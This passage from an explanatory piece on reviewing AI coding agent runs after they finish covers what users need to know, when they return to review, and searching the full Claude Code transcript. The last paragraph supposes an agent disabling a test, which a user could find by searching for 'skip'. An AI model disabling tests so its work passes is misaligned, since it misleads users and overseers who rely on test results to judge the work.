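At the end of a run, it is too late to save the agent's time by interrupting, and the user has to decide whether to accept the work. They need to know what changed, what the test results were, what the agent couldn't find and which claims have no evidence. Some signs of trouble during the run may no longer matter. If the agent read five irrelevant files before finding the right one, someone watching live might reasonably have interrupted, but a reviewer can ignore those files.

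Many people will look at the steps only after the agent has finished. Eight of the twelve participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do something else while the agent ran, then return to review its work. If Claude often runs for hours, as Cherny says, few of its users will watch the whole time. These people would miss names that appear only while a step is running, so the summary lines should keep the names after the step finishes (inferred).

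Returning users also need a way to search. In fullscreen mode, Claude Code can write the whole conversation into the terminal with all tool output expanded, so the user can search it as ordinary text. A programmer who suspected that the agent had disabled a test could search for "skip" and find the line in seconds. But most programmers would have no reason to search for a skipped test unless a summary mentioned it.
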